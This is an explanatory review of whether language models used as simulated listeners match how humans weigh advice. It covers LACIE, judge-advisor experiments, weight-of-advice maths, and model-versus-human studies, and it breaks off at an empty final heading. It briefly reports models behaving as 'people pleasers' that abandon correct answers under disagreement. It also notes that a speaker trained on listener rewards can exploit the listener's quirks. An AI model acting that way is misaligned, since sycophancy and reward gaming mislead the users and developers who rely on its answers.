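# Do simulated listeners reproduce how humans weigh confident advice?

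## What is a simulated listener, and what would it have to reproduce?

A simulated listener is a language model that stands in for a person who receives an answer and decides what to do with it. Developers use one to test or train another language model, the speaker, on whether a reader would believe its answers, act on them or prefer them to alternatives. Psychologists studied people in this position long before language models existed, mostly in research on advice taking, and their experiments provide a standard for judging the simulation.

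*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) uses a simple simulated listener. A speaker model answers a trivia question in a sentence or two and indicates how confident it is. A second model, the listener, then reads the question and the answer. Its prompt tells it to pretend it knows nothing about the world, and to accept the answer if it sounds confident and reject it otherwise. The prompt includes two worked examples about who wrote *Paradise Lost*, in which the listener accepts an answer stated with "100% sure" confidence and rejects one described as a random guess. Neither example includes the writer's name, because the developers remove the answer from the text before the listener sees it. They did this after finding that the listener had difficulty ignoring its own knowledge, and that it accepted most outputs when speaker and listener were the same model.

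The listener therefore judges tone with the content blanked out. One question in the study asked which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from Coolio's song "Gangsta's Paradise". The untrained speaker answered *I'm Your Woman* with no sign of doubt, but the right answer is *Dangerous Minds*. This kind of listener cannot catch the mistake. Its designers intended this, because they wanted to know how the answer would strike someone who does not know the right one.

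Simulated listeners are cheaper and faster than human ones. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues needed 100,000 verdicts, one on each of ten answers to 10,000 questions. In a much smaller check with people, they paid $1.66 for a batch of 20 answers. At that rate, one human verdict on every training answer would cost about $8,300 before bonuses and fees, and at seven to ten minutes a batch it would take roughly 580 to 830 hours of work. A laboratory could afford that once, but paying it again after every change to the speaker or the questions would be harder. Speed matters even more, because during training the developers consulted the listener after every ten updates to choose the best version of the speaker, and no panel of annotators could keep up with that.

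A simulated listener is also repeatable. With fixed weights and a fixed prompt, a model gives the same probability for the same text, so several speakers can face an identical audience. People tire, and some already know the answers. In the human check, the annotators knew roughly a fifth of the answers beforehand, and the researchers had to discard those items.

### Three kinds of listener

Simulated listeners differ in their output, and the output settles which human behaviour makes a fair comparison.

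An accept-or-reject listener, like the one in *LACIE*, returns a decision. *LACIE* gets this decision by applying a cut-off of 0.66 to its listener's probability of answering yes. The human counterpart is uptake, which is what a person does with advice, whether that means accepting it, changing an answer or acting on it.

Other simulated listeners return a probability forecast. The model reads the speaker's text and estimates how likely the answer is to be right, or how likely some event is to happen. The natural comparison is with the estimate a person would give after reading the same text. A forecast of 0.66 is easily confused with a 0.66 probability of saying yes, but the forecast is about the world and can be checked against what turns out to be true, while the probability of a yes describes only how likely the listener is to accept the answer.

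A rating or preference listener scores an answer, for instance on how convincing it is, or picks the better of two. Its human counterpart is a person filling in a questionnaire, who can rate an answer highly and then not act on it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues asked people about acting and rating separately on their annotation form, first whether to accept a teammate's answer and later how convincing the teammate had been.

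### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of the human evidence comes from one experimental design, which Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) explains that research on groups had mostly studied equals who decide together, while research on individuals had left other people out. Neither covered cases like a patient with a doctor or a manager with a consultant, where one person decides and answers for the result and the other only advises. In the experiment, the human listener is the decision maker, or "judge", who gives a first answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer.

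Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran a typical version. Twenty-seven students each completed 60 trials estimating the airline distance between European Union capitals. On each trial, a student entered an estimate and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7, saw an advisor's estimate, then gave a final estimate and a new confidence rating. A program, rather than a real advisor, produced the advice by shifting the student's first estimate up or down by between 5 and 75 per cent, which let the researchers control how far apart the two estimates were.

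The usual measure of uptake in such experiments is the weight of advice, and later papers credit the formula to Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a listener first guesses 100, sees advice of 160 and settles on 118. The listener has moved 18 of the 60 points between the first guess and the advice, so the weight on the advice is 0.30. The final answer is a blend of 70 per cent first guess and 30 per cent advice. A weight of 0 means that the listener ignored the advice, 1 that they adopted it, and 0.5 that they averaged the two. People often give advice less weight than its quality warrants, which psychologists call egocentric discounting.

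The formula fails when the advice equals the first guess, because the denominator is then zero. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, applied it to contestants on a Norwegian game show and dropped three of 147 cases for this reason. The weight can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In the example above, a final answer of 172 overshoots the advice and gives a weight of 1.2, while a final answer of 94 moves away from the advice and gives −0.1. Researchers commonly change weights above 1 to 1 and weights below 0 to 0, as Løhre and Halkjelsvik did in ten cases. Weights outside the range are rare among people, perhaps under 5 per cent, according to *Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006), a review of the first decade of this research.

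*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) compared how over 1,100 crowdworkers used identical advice labelled as coming from a human or an AI. It trimmed the weight on advice less tightly than some studies do, to between −5 and 5, because people who combine advice with their own knowledge may end up surer than the advice was. The choice of limits probably matters little for people but could matter a good deal for model listeners, because we can't assume that models overshoot the advice as rarely as people do, and tight trimming would hide the difference.

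Advice can have an effect even when its weight is zero. Schultze and colleagues found that when advice was very close to a student's first estimate, the student usually kept the estimate but became more confident in it. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* makes a similar observation and proposes measuring changes in the probabilities a person assigns to all possible answers, whereas the weight of advice measures only the change in their best guess.

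*Is It Best to Have It All* (Chang, 2014) recounts that Bonaccio and Dalal's review separates judgment tasks, in which people estimate a quantity, from choice tasks, in which they pick an option and there are no numbers to average. For choice tasks, researchers count the share of final decisions that match the advice. Treffenstädt notes that this measure is coarse unless each person makes many decisions. It is still the human measure most comparable to the responses of a simulated listener that can only accept or reject advice.

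The *LACIE* listener is still not very close to a person in a judge-advisor experiment, who commits to an answer before the advice arrives. The listener gives no answer beforehand, so it has no initial opinion to weigh against the advice, and its weight of advice can't be calculated. A better match may be the "blindfold" condition in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012), where participants judged the calories in foods from other people's estimates and had no chance to form their own first.

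### Calibration and preference training

The main automatic scores in *LACIE* measure how well confidence tracks the truth, not how closely the listener resembles a person. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. A listener that puts 70 per cent confidence in each of a hundred answers is well calibrated if about seventy of them are right.

Expected calibration error measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, and a lower value is better. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If the average confidence in one bin is 0.9 and 60 per cent of its answers are right, the gap is 0.3. If another bin averages 0.6 and half its answers are right, the gap is 0.1. If the two bins hold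 equal numbers of answers, the error is 0.2.

AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidence ratings, not their level. It is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance performance is 0.5 and perfect sorting is 1. AUROC and calibration error can disagree badly. For example, a listener with confidence of 0.91 in every right answer and 0.90 in every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, but if half the answers are wrong and all the answers fall in one bin, its calibration error is about 0.4.

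Both scores compare confidence with the answer key, and neither uses data from human listeners. A simulated listener that always knew the truth would score perfectly on both without resembling any human listener.

Preference training takes pairs of answers to the same question, one better and one worse, and adjusts the speaker to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse. *LACIE* uses direct preference optimization, which trains on the pairs directly, without training a separate model to score answers. When a simulated listener's verdict helps decide which answer is better, that verdict is a listener reward, and the speaker can learn any oddity in how the listener weighs confidence.

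### Four tests of fidelity

A faithful simulated listener would have to match people in four respects: how much they follow advice on average, how each cue affects this, how much they differ from one another, and how their response changes over repeated advice. A listener that matches people in one respect may not match them in the others.

The average level of uptake is the easiest property to check. Researchers can give people and the model the same questions and advice, then compare the mean weight of advice or the share of answers accepted. It is also the easiest to fake, because developers can set it themselves. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues set their cut-off at the median of the listener's probabilities on the training data, so about half of the training answers counted as accepted however credulous the listener was. This is a reasonable way to build training pairs, but the resulting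 acceptance rate is not evidence of how credulous people are.

To measure the effect of a cue, an experimenter changes one feature of the advice, such as a confidence marker or a description of the advisor's expertise, holds the rest constant, and measures how much uptake changes. A model could match people's average uptake exactly while responding to the wrong cues, for instance to the length of an answer where people respond to the advisor's record. It would also have to reproduce the relative sizes of the cues' effects. Bonaccio, in *Determining the relative importance of antecedents to advice utilization during decision-making*, varied the advisor's expertise, confidence and intentions and the presence of other advisors within a single study, because earlier work had examined them separately and could not rank them. The prompt in *LACIE* fixes the ranking in advance by instructing the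 listener to go by confidence and ignore plausibility. Whether people behave that way has to be tested. Matching the effects of cues is arguably the most important test for preference training, because the method compares answers to the same question, and a listener that is too trusting across the board may still rank them correctly.

Averages also hide differences between people. If ten people all move 30 per cent of the way to the advice, their mean weight is 0.30. If seven ignore the advice and three adopt it completely, the mean is still 0.30, but bad advice harms only those three. Human data look more like the second case. Løhre and Halkjelsvik describe a pattern that recurs across studies, with peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1, where people keep their own answer, average it with the advice or switch to the advice. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed three sets of advice-taking data and found three peaks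 in each, as well as individual differences in whether people tended to choose one answer or average the two. One model under one prompt has no obvious equivalent to these differences. Its 0.66 might mean 66 acceptances in a hundred, but it does not show a group who nearly always refuse, and repeated samples from the same model vary randomly, without stable differences in temperament.

Lastly, people revise their trust in a source as its advice accumulates. *Integrating Advice and Experience* (Collins, Percy and colleagues, 2011) adapted a standard learning experiment to study how people learn which sources to believe. Participants who had only advice to go on learned a source's reliability much as people learn the value of any other predictive cue. To reproduce this, a simulated listener would need some memory of the speaker's earlier answers and how they turned out, and would have to revise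 its trust at roughly the human rate. The *LACIE* listener reads each question and answer in isolation, so a confident error on one question doesn't reduce its trust in the speaker on the next.

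## How far do people move towards advice?

In most laboratory experiments, people move between a quarter and two-fifths of the way from their own estimate to the advice. This improves their answers, though usually by less than it could.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 undergraduates to date 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students gave first answers to all 15 before seeing any advice. A computer then drew each piece of advice at random from 50 answers that similar students had given in an earlier study. Students earned a shekel, about 30 cents, for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

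The mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. Poor advice doesn't explain the low weights, because the advisors' dates were off by 49.6 years on average, compared with about 56 for the students' own first answers. Moving even this far towards the advice cut the students' average error by about a fifth, to 44.8 years. Yaniv also used the true dates to calculate the best weight for each trial, which averaged 0.44. Raising the weight by 0.17 on every trial, to match that average, would have reduced errors by only another 3 to 6 per cent, a gain he could not distinguish from chance.

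Bailey and colleagues (2023) pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found a mean weight on advice of 0.39, which Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite as the current laboratory average. The mean was 0.32 when the experimenters' description of the advisor suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. People therefore gave a neutrally described advisor only slightly more weight than one described as poor. Age, gender and the individualism of a country's culture did not predict the weight, although few of the samples included children or people over 65. When the description was neutral, people gave advice a weight of 0.35 on questions with a definite answer and 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones, such as forecasting a share price.

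The average of 0.39 may be somewhat too high. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the literature, and the common practice of setting negative weights to zero also raises the mean. The average also covers very different situations. Sampling error accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation between results, and the rest reflected real differences between studies or between conditions within them.

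The 49 contestants in the Norwegian game show that Løhre and Halkjelsvik analysed were an exception to the general pattern. They gave advice a mean weight of 0.58, slightly more than they gave their own estimates. They guessed at odd quantities, such as how far a cow walks in 24 hours, and asked for help from relatives, celebrities or the average viewer in their home town. High stakes don't seem to explain the result. The sum at stake in the last round averaged about a month's salary, but contestants playing for more in that round gave advice no more weight. Being able to choose when to take advice doesn't explain it either, because the weight was just as high in the final rounds, when most contestants had to use up the help they had saved. The difficulty of the questions and the advisors' presence in the studio may explain it. Løhre and Halkjelsvik also cite a 2022 study in which general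 practitioners judged the risk of cancer in hypothetical patients and gave an algorithm's advice a mean weight of 0.54.

### How much weight would be best?

Whether a weight of 0.39 is too low depends on how accurate the advisor is. Suppose that a person's first estimate equals the true value plus an error e₁, and the advice equals the true value plus an error e₂. Both errors average zero, so neither source is biased, and they are independent of each other. Their variances, which here are the average squared errors, are σ₁² for the first estimate and σ₂² for the advice. If the person puts weight w on the advice, the error of the final answer is (1 − w)e₁ + we₂. Independence makes the cross term average zero, which leaves:

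expected squared error = (1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂²

The slope of this expression with respect to w is −2(1 − w)σ₁² + 2wσ₂². Setting the slope to zero gives the minimum:

best weight of advice = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

If the two sources are equally accurate, the best weight is one half, and the expected squared error is half that of a single guess. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) derive the same formula in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* by assuming normally distributed errors. In their example, the listener's error variance is 3 and the advisor's is 1, so the best weight on the advice is 0.75. The combined estimate then has an expected squared error of 0.75, compared with 1 for the advice alone, so even a much less accurate first guess can improve the estimate.

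The formula can also be used to work out what people would have to believe for their behaviour to make sense. A weight of 0.37 is best when the advisor's error variance is 1.7 times one's own, so that the advisor's typical error is about 30 per cent larger. That is a plausible belief about a stranger, but it can't be true of everyone when researchers draw advisors and participants from the same pool. The weight of 0.48 for advisors with a high-quality description would be right if they were slightly less accurate than the listener. If they are in fact more accurate, people still give their advice too little weight.

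Averaging helps less when the errors are not independent. For two equally accurate sources whose errors have correlation ρ, the best weight is still one half, but the expected squared error falls only to (1 + ρ)/2 times that of a single guess. On the game show, contestants and advisors erred in the same direction on 117 of 147 occasions. Løhre and Halkjelsvik calculated that always averaging would have reduced the contestants' typical error only from 22 to 21 per cent of the answer scale.

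### What the average weight hides

Bednarik and Schultze summarise four experiments by Soll and Larrick (2009), in which people chose one estimate outright in close to half of all cases, usually their own rather than the advisor's. They took the simple average in about 20 per cent of cases and some other blend in more than 30 per cent. Løhre and Halkjelsvik report that, across those experiments and three other studies, participants rejected the advice completely between 25 and 60 per cent of the time and adopted it completely 2 to 13 per cent of the time.

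Accuracy depends on how the weights vary between people, as well as on their mean. Suppose a listener and an advisor make independent errors, and each one's guess has an expected squared error of 1. If every listener puts a weight of 0.37 on the advice, the expected squared error is 0.63² + 0.37², or 0.53, which is barely worse than the 0.50 they would get by weighting both guesses equally. If half the listeners ignore the advice and half give it a weight of 0.74, the mean weight is still 0.37. But the first half have an expected squared error of 1 and the second half have 0.26² + 0.74², or 0.62, so the average is 0.81.

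For equally accurate sources, the expected squared error for a weight w can be rewritten as 0.5 + 2(w − 0.5)². Averaged over a group, it becomes:

0.5 + 2(mean weight − 0.5)² + 2 × (variance of the weights)

In the example, the low mean adds 0.03 to the error and the spread adds 0.27. A simulated listener that always moved 37 per cent of the way would match the example's human mean, but it would make advice look far more useful than it was to the people it simulates. The calculation assumes that people ignore good and bad advice equally often. People have some ability to tell the two apart, so the spread probably adds less error than calculated.

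Choosing one estimate instead of averaging the two can be sensible when one source is much better than the other. Averaging gives an expected squared error of (σ₁² + σ₂²)/4, where σ₁² is one's own error variance and σ₂² is the advisor's, while keeping one's own answer gives σ₁². Averaging therefore beats keeping one's own answer when the advisor's error variance is less than three times one's own, and it beats adopting the advice when the advisor's variance is more than a third of one's own. Bednarik and Schultze point out that a chooser who misjudges which source is better loses a lot of accuracy, whereas combining the estimates always gives the better one some weight.

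Because so many weights are exactly 0 or 1, some researchers now model the response to advice in two stages. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) describes a "dual hurdle" model of this kind. In the first stage, a person declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise. The second stage estimates how far those who compromise move. Each stage has its own predictors, so a cue such as the advisor's competence can affect whether people move at all, how far they move, or both.

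In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues (2026) applied such a model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise, which they defined as any weight strictly between 0 and 1, was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. Soll and Larrick found that people often choose one estimate outright, but exact averages and other blends together still made up about half the responses in their experiments. Strategies differed greatly between studies and between participants in Helmer and colleagues' data, and in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised. The mix of strategies that a simulated listener should reproduce therefore depends on the task.

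### Distance and the listener's own confidence

How far people move also depends on the distance between the advice and their first answer. Yaniv varied this distance in two further experiments. In one, with 48 participants, he took the advice from other students' real answers, at average distances of about 24, 50 and 94 years. In the other, with 76 participants, the computer added or subtracted a set number of years, ranging from 15–20 for near advice to 70–75 for far advice. He split each group at the median accuracy of their first answers. The table gives the mean weight of advice.

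| Source of advice and students' knowledge | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers, more knowledgeable | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Real answers, less knowledgeable | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Computer-generated, more knowledgeable | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computer-generated, less knowledgeable | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The more knowledgeable students gave less weight to advice the further it was from their own answer. Yaniv suggests that they took a large gap as a sign that the advisor was wrong, while the less knowledgeable took it as a sign that they were wrong themselves. When the advice consisted of real answers, the less knowledgeable students hardly discounted it and reduced their errors by 27 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the more knowledgeable. In *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007) showed participants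 two, four or eight opinions, and the participants similarly discounted
 the ones far from their own heavily.

Three broad distance categories are too coarse to show what happens when advice is very close to a person's first answer. Schultze and colleagues used 15 distances and found that the weight people give advice starts low, rises steeply and then declines slowly as the distance grows. In their first experiment, where the advisor was supposedly among the best of 100, students kept their first answer about 80 per cent of the time when the advice was closest to it. This share fell quickly and levelled off once the gap reached about 20 per cent. A second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the calories in food, produced the same curve. The students kept moving further in absolute terms as the gap grew, even while the fraction of the gap they moved was shrinking.

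Ignoring advice very close to one's own guess makes little difference to the final estimate. Someone who guesses 1,000 kilometres and hears 1,050 would move less than 20 kilometres at a weight of 0.37. But the average counts a weight of zero equally whether the gap between guess and advice is trivial or huge, so an experimenter can lower the average weight just by offering more near advice. Any comparison between people and a simulated listener has to give both the same gaps.

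People who are confident in their first answer tend to take less advice, according to earlier reviews that Bailey and colleagues cite. Yaniv's results fit this, though he sorted his students by accuracy and not by how sure they felt. In the game show, a more indirect test, contestants gave advice less weight when they had won a larger share of earlier rounds without help. A rise of 50 percentage points in that share went with a fall of about 0.5 in the weight. Løhre and Halkjelsvik found this only when they compared each contestant with themselves at different points in the game, not when they compared different contestants, and the result was barely statistically significant. Bailey and colleagues also found that differences in confidence between studies did not significantly predict how much advice people took, but confidence varies from question to question, so study averages are a poor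 way to detect its effect.

### Why do people discount advice?

Yaniv's explanation is that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for someone else's. In his sample question, a student who has dated the Suez Canal to 1905 learns that "advisor K" said 1830. The student can remember whatever led to 1905 but has no reasons for 1830. This would explain why the more knowledgeable students discounted advice more, since they had more reasons to remember. It also fits the experiment with computer-generated advice, half of which pointed towards the true date and half away from it. Students gave more weight to the advice that pointed towards the true date, presumably because they could remember more in its favour.

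Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, compared revising one's own estimate with combining two other people's estimates. Participants often ignored the advice when revising but averaged when combining, even though they received identical feedback about accuracy. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel likewise argue that holding a prior opinion biases the weight people give to advice. Both findings fit Yaniv's explanation, because a person combining two strangers' estimates knows the reasons for neither, but they would also fit if people simply trusted themselves more.

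Jaquiery's *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* describes an experiment that separates these possibilities better. Researchers collected people's first estimates and later showed them again alongside advice. On some questions they secretly swapped the labels, so that the participant's real estimate appeared as the advice and the advisor's number as the participant's own. People put more weight on whichever number was labelled as their own. If they had been relying on private reasons for their estimates, they should have favoured the real estimate under either label. A defender of Yaniv's view could reply that participants had forgotten their reasons by then and used the label as a reminder of which number they had thought about. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people weigh the evidence for each number afresh.

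Another explanation is that people think they are more accurate than the advisor. Yaniv rejected this kind of self-serving bias because his students adjusted to how much they knew and participants in earlier work adjusted to the quality of the advice. But people can make these adjustments and still consistently overrate their own accuracy relative to the advisor's. Bednarik and Schultze model such a bias by multiplying the true ratio of the advisor's error variance to the listener's by a fixed factor. With a factor of 3 and an equally accurate advisor, the listener gives the advice a weight of 0.25, close to what Yaniv observed. The listener still gives a better advisor more weight and a worse one less.

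The results on difficult questions also favour this explanation. Jaquiery cites evidence that people underestimate themselves relative to others when a task is hard, which would help to explain why the game-show contestants and Yaniv's less knowledgeable students gave advice about half the weight or more. The feedback in Soll and Mannes's experiment is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Participants had the same information about accuracy in both tasks and still treated their own estimates differently, so those who thought themselves more accurate must have kept believing this despite the feedback.

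The most charitable explanation is that people discount advice out of sensible caution, learned or inherited from a world in which some advisors are careless or self-interested. In *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, Jaquiery simulated populations of 1,000 agents over 100 generations. Each agent made 60 estimates, combining its own opinion with other agents' advice using a fixed weight that its offspring inherited with occasional mutations. More accurate agents had more offspring. When advisors never misled anyone and were as accurate as the agents they advised, equal weighting was the best policy, and populations in longer simulations settled on it. When between 0.6 and 0.9 per cent of the advice was badly misleading, the populations evolved to give advice a weight of only 0.2 to 0.3. The same range evolved when all the advice was honest but about 30 per cent noisier than the agents'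 own estimates. Some discounting also evolved among equally able, honest agents who differed in how they expressed confidence.

The size of these effects is harder to accept than their direction. For agents of average accuracy, the error formula above implies that a 0.9 per cent rate of misleading advice should lower the best weight only from 0.50 to about 0.47. The best weight for advice that is 30 per cent noisier is 0.37, but the simulated agents gave it less. The agents also could not learn which advisors to trust, judge whether advice was plausible or get feedback, all of which people can do to some extent.

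Jaquiery then tested whether people adjust to the risk of being misled. Participants dated historical events with advice from two advisors, one who would supposedly give the best advice possible and one who might sometimes try to mislead them. A computer generated both advisors' answers in the same way. When participants rated an answer as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the trustworthy advisor and 0.48 if it came from the suspect one. That comparison included only 15 people. In a second experiment, with a new advisor on every question and labels that applied to whole groups of advisors, the weights were 0.55 and 0.44 among 43 people. The evidence for a difference in this experiment fell just short of the threshold Jaquiery had set.

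People discount advice more after a warning, even when they believe the advice is honest. When the advisor was supposedly doing their best, discounting disappeared in both experiments, at least for advice that participants rated as honest. Jaquiery notes, however, that the task is hard and tends to produce high weights anyway. In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan gave pairs of players a real reason for mistrust by adding a competitive incentive, which led to more dishonest advice and made advice less influential.

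This evidence doesn't show that suspicion causes discounting when nobody has raised the possibility of deceit. Yaniv's advisors were fellow students who had answered the questions in an earlier study and had nothing to gain by misleading anyone. If the students they advised were cautious, it must have been out of habit. The figures from Bailey and colleagues fit that explanation, since people gave an advisor with no description nearly as little weight as one described as poor. But the figures fit equally well with people assuming that they know more than a stranger does. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that removes any reason for mistrust without changing people's beliefs about accuracy, and Jaquiery's labels may have changed both mistrust and those beliefs.

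## Do model listeners hold on to a first opinion as people do?

When researchers give language models a first opinion and then advice, the models usually abandon or adjust the opinion more often than people do. They keep it more often when it appears in the conversation as their own earlier answer. However, in one task where two agents had to make a joint decision, they gave each other's views less weight than people did.

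The closest test is a short conference paper by Rieger and Roesler (2026), *ChatGPT is a people pleaser, especially when taking human vs. AI advice*, which compared model agents with human participants in a judge-advisor task. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, summarise the result in one sentence: the agents moved their first estimates towards the advice far more readily than people did, rarely kept their first judgment and varied much less. The summary gives the direction of the difference but not its size, and it omits weights, sample sizes and model versions. For comparison, people in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gave a single forecast from a company's AI a weight of 0.38. Against that figure, "far more readily" could mean anything from averaging the advice with the first estimate to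 adopting every piece of advice outright.

People often reject advice completely, but the agents rarely kept their first judgment. This difference probably matters more than the average weight the agents gave to advice, because a simulated listener could match the human average and still almost never reject advice.

### Simulating 391 people one at a time

Pohl and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison, though it concerns opinions rather than facts. They recruited 430 people in the UK through Prolific, a website that supplies study participants, and analysed answers from the 391 who completed the survey on time. The topics were universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. On each topic, participants rated their agreement with a statement from −2 to 2, read three comments from a Reddit forum devoted to changing people's minds, and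 rated the statement again. They also ranked the comments from most to least convincing.

Six models then simulated each participant: GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The prompt contained the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and actual first rating, followed by the same three comments. The model had to give the person's second rating and ranking.

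The simulated ratings were close to the human ones on average, and only Llama's differed systematically, by 0.12 points. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in this average, as some differences on individual topics did. For individual participants, the average error ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini to 0.90 for Llama on a five-point scale. Errors of this size are not obviously impressive, because a program that copied everyone's first rating would be exactly right about each person who didn't move.

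The models did worse at matching how people changed their ratings. On every topic, people were far more likely than the models to leave their rating unchanged. When people changed it, they tended to move further, whereas the models made many one-point adjustments. Under the two-stage account of advice taking, the models declined advice too rarely and moved too little when they accepted it. These errors partly offset each other, so the average size of a change was only slightly larger for the models than for people. Most of the models also gave too many neutral ratings and too few strong ones.

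The models' rankings of the comments were unrelated to people's. Pohl and colleagues measured agreement with a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. The averages for the six models fell between −0.04 and 0.02. Some of this failure may be unavoidable, because the participants disagreed so much that perhaps nothing in a person's profile could have predicted their ranking. But the models tended to favour the same comments whichever participant they were simulating, so a developer who relied on them would wrongly conclude that certain arguments were broadly convincing.

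The models also responded to wording that made little difference to people. Half the participants saw a statement in favour of universal basic income and half saw one against it. After they read the comments, support for the policy fell by 0.43 points in the first group and 0.36 in the second. In Gemini's simulations, it fell by 0.54 and 0.05 points respectively.

The true first rating was essential. In a further experiment, the models had to guess each person's first rating from the rest of the profile and then update from that guess. All six guessed unrealistic first ratings, and their second ratings then differed systematically from people's. But removing the demographic details and personality scores had no consistent effect on the three models tested this way. At least on these topics, a detailed persona is therefore a poor substitute for knowing what someone thought beforehand.

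It isn't clear how far these results apply to factual advice. A reader who isn't persuaded by an argument about penalty shootouts may not have made a mistake, but someone who ignores an accurate date for the Suez Canal misses a chance to give a better answer. Because the opinions had no right answer, we can't tell from this study whether the models changed theirs too much, only that they changed them differently from the people they were simulating.

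### When a model can see its own first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested models on factual questions, with no human participants. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options. A second prompt then described another model, stated its accuracy (between 50 and 100 per cent) and reported its answer. This advisor was fictitious, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. In half the conditions the model's first answer stayed in the conversation, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx". This manipulation is impossible with people, who can't be made to forget what they have just said.

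The table shows how often each model changed its answer when the advisor disagreed.

| Model | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

Seeing the first answer roughly halved how often three of the models changed it, but barely affected how often GPT-4o did. A fifth, a small DeepSeek model, did not follow the advice at all. Some of the changes made when the first answer was hidden weren't responses to advice. When the advisor gave no answer, GPT-4o still changed its answer in 35.2 per cent of cases if its first answer was hidden, compared with 0.7 per cent if it was visible.

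A model might keep a visible answer just by copying it. To test this, the researchers asked the model which of two numbers was even and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed this wrong answer 74.5 per cent of the time but its own visible answers only 8.8 per cent of the time, so it was doing more than copying.

When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size, the tendency to keep it disappeared. The rate of change was 33.2 per cent with the answer shown and 31.3 per cent with it hidden. This is probably the closest resemblance to human behaviour in any of these studies, because people also put more weight on a number labelled as their own, even when an experimenter has secretly swapped the labels.

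The models differed from people in how strongly they reacted to disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues compared them with an ideal listener that combines its own confidence with the advisor's accuracy using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose that a listener has confidence p in its first answer and that an advisor with accuracy a names the other option. If the two make their errors independently, the probability that the first answer is right becomes:

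p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

This is above one half only when p is greater than a, so the ideal listener changes its answer only if the advisor's accuracy is higher than the listener's confidence. If a listener is 80 per cent confident and an advisor with 70 per cent accuracy disagrees, the listener should lower its confidence to 63 per cent and keep its answer.

Gemma 3 12B changed its answer much more readily when it couldn't see its first answer. Against an advisor with 70 per cent accuracy, it switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above about 0.96. The ideal cut-off is 0.70. Against an advisor with 60 per cent accuracy, the cut-off was 0.92. An advisor with 50 per cent accuracy was no better than a coin toss and should have had no influence, but the cut-off was still 0.77. Across all levels of accuracy, disagreement lowered the model's confidence 2.6 times as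 much as Bayes' rule warranted, while agreement raised it only about 1.1 times as much. For disagreement, the ratio was 3.4 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.4 for GPT-4o.

People in judge-advisor experiments usually give advice too little weight, whereas the models overreact to disagreement. Showing a model its own first answer can make it look more human in this respect, but it does so by adding a second error, an undue boost in confidence. When Gemma 3 27B could see its answer and an advisor disagreed, its confidence averaged only 0.007 above the ideal, because the boost almost exactly cancelled the overreaction. The same two tendencies left Gemma 3 12B overconfident by 0.09 and GPT-4o underconfident by 0.25. A developer who checked only the average could therefore approve one model and reject another for reasons that have little to do with how either handles advice.

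These models are now old, and the advice always came from another model. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that models give more weight to human experts than to other models, so a human advisor might have changed these models' answers more.

### Two agents sharing a decision

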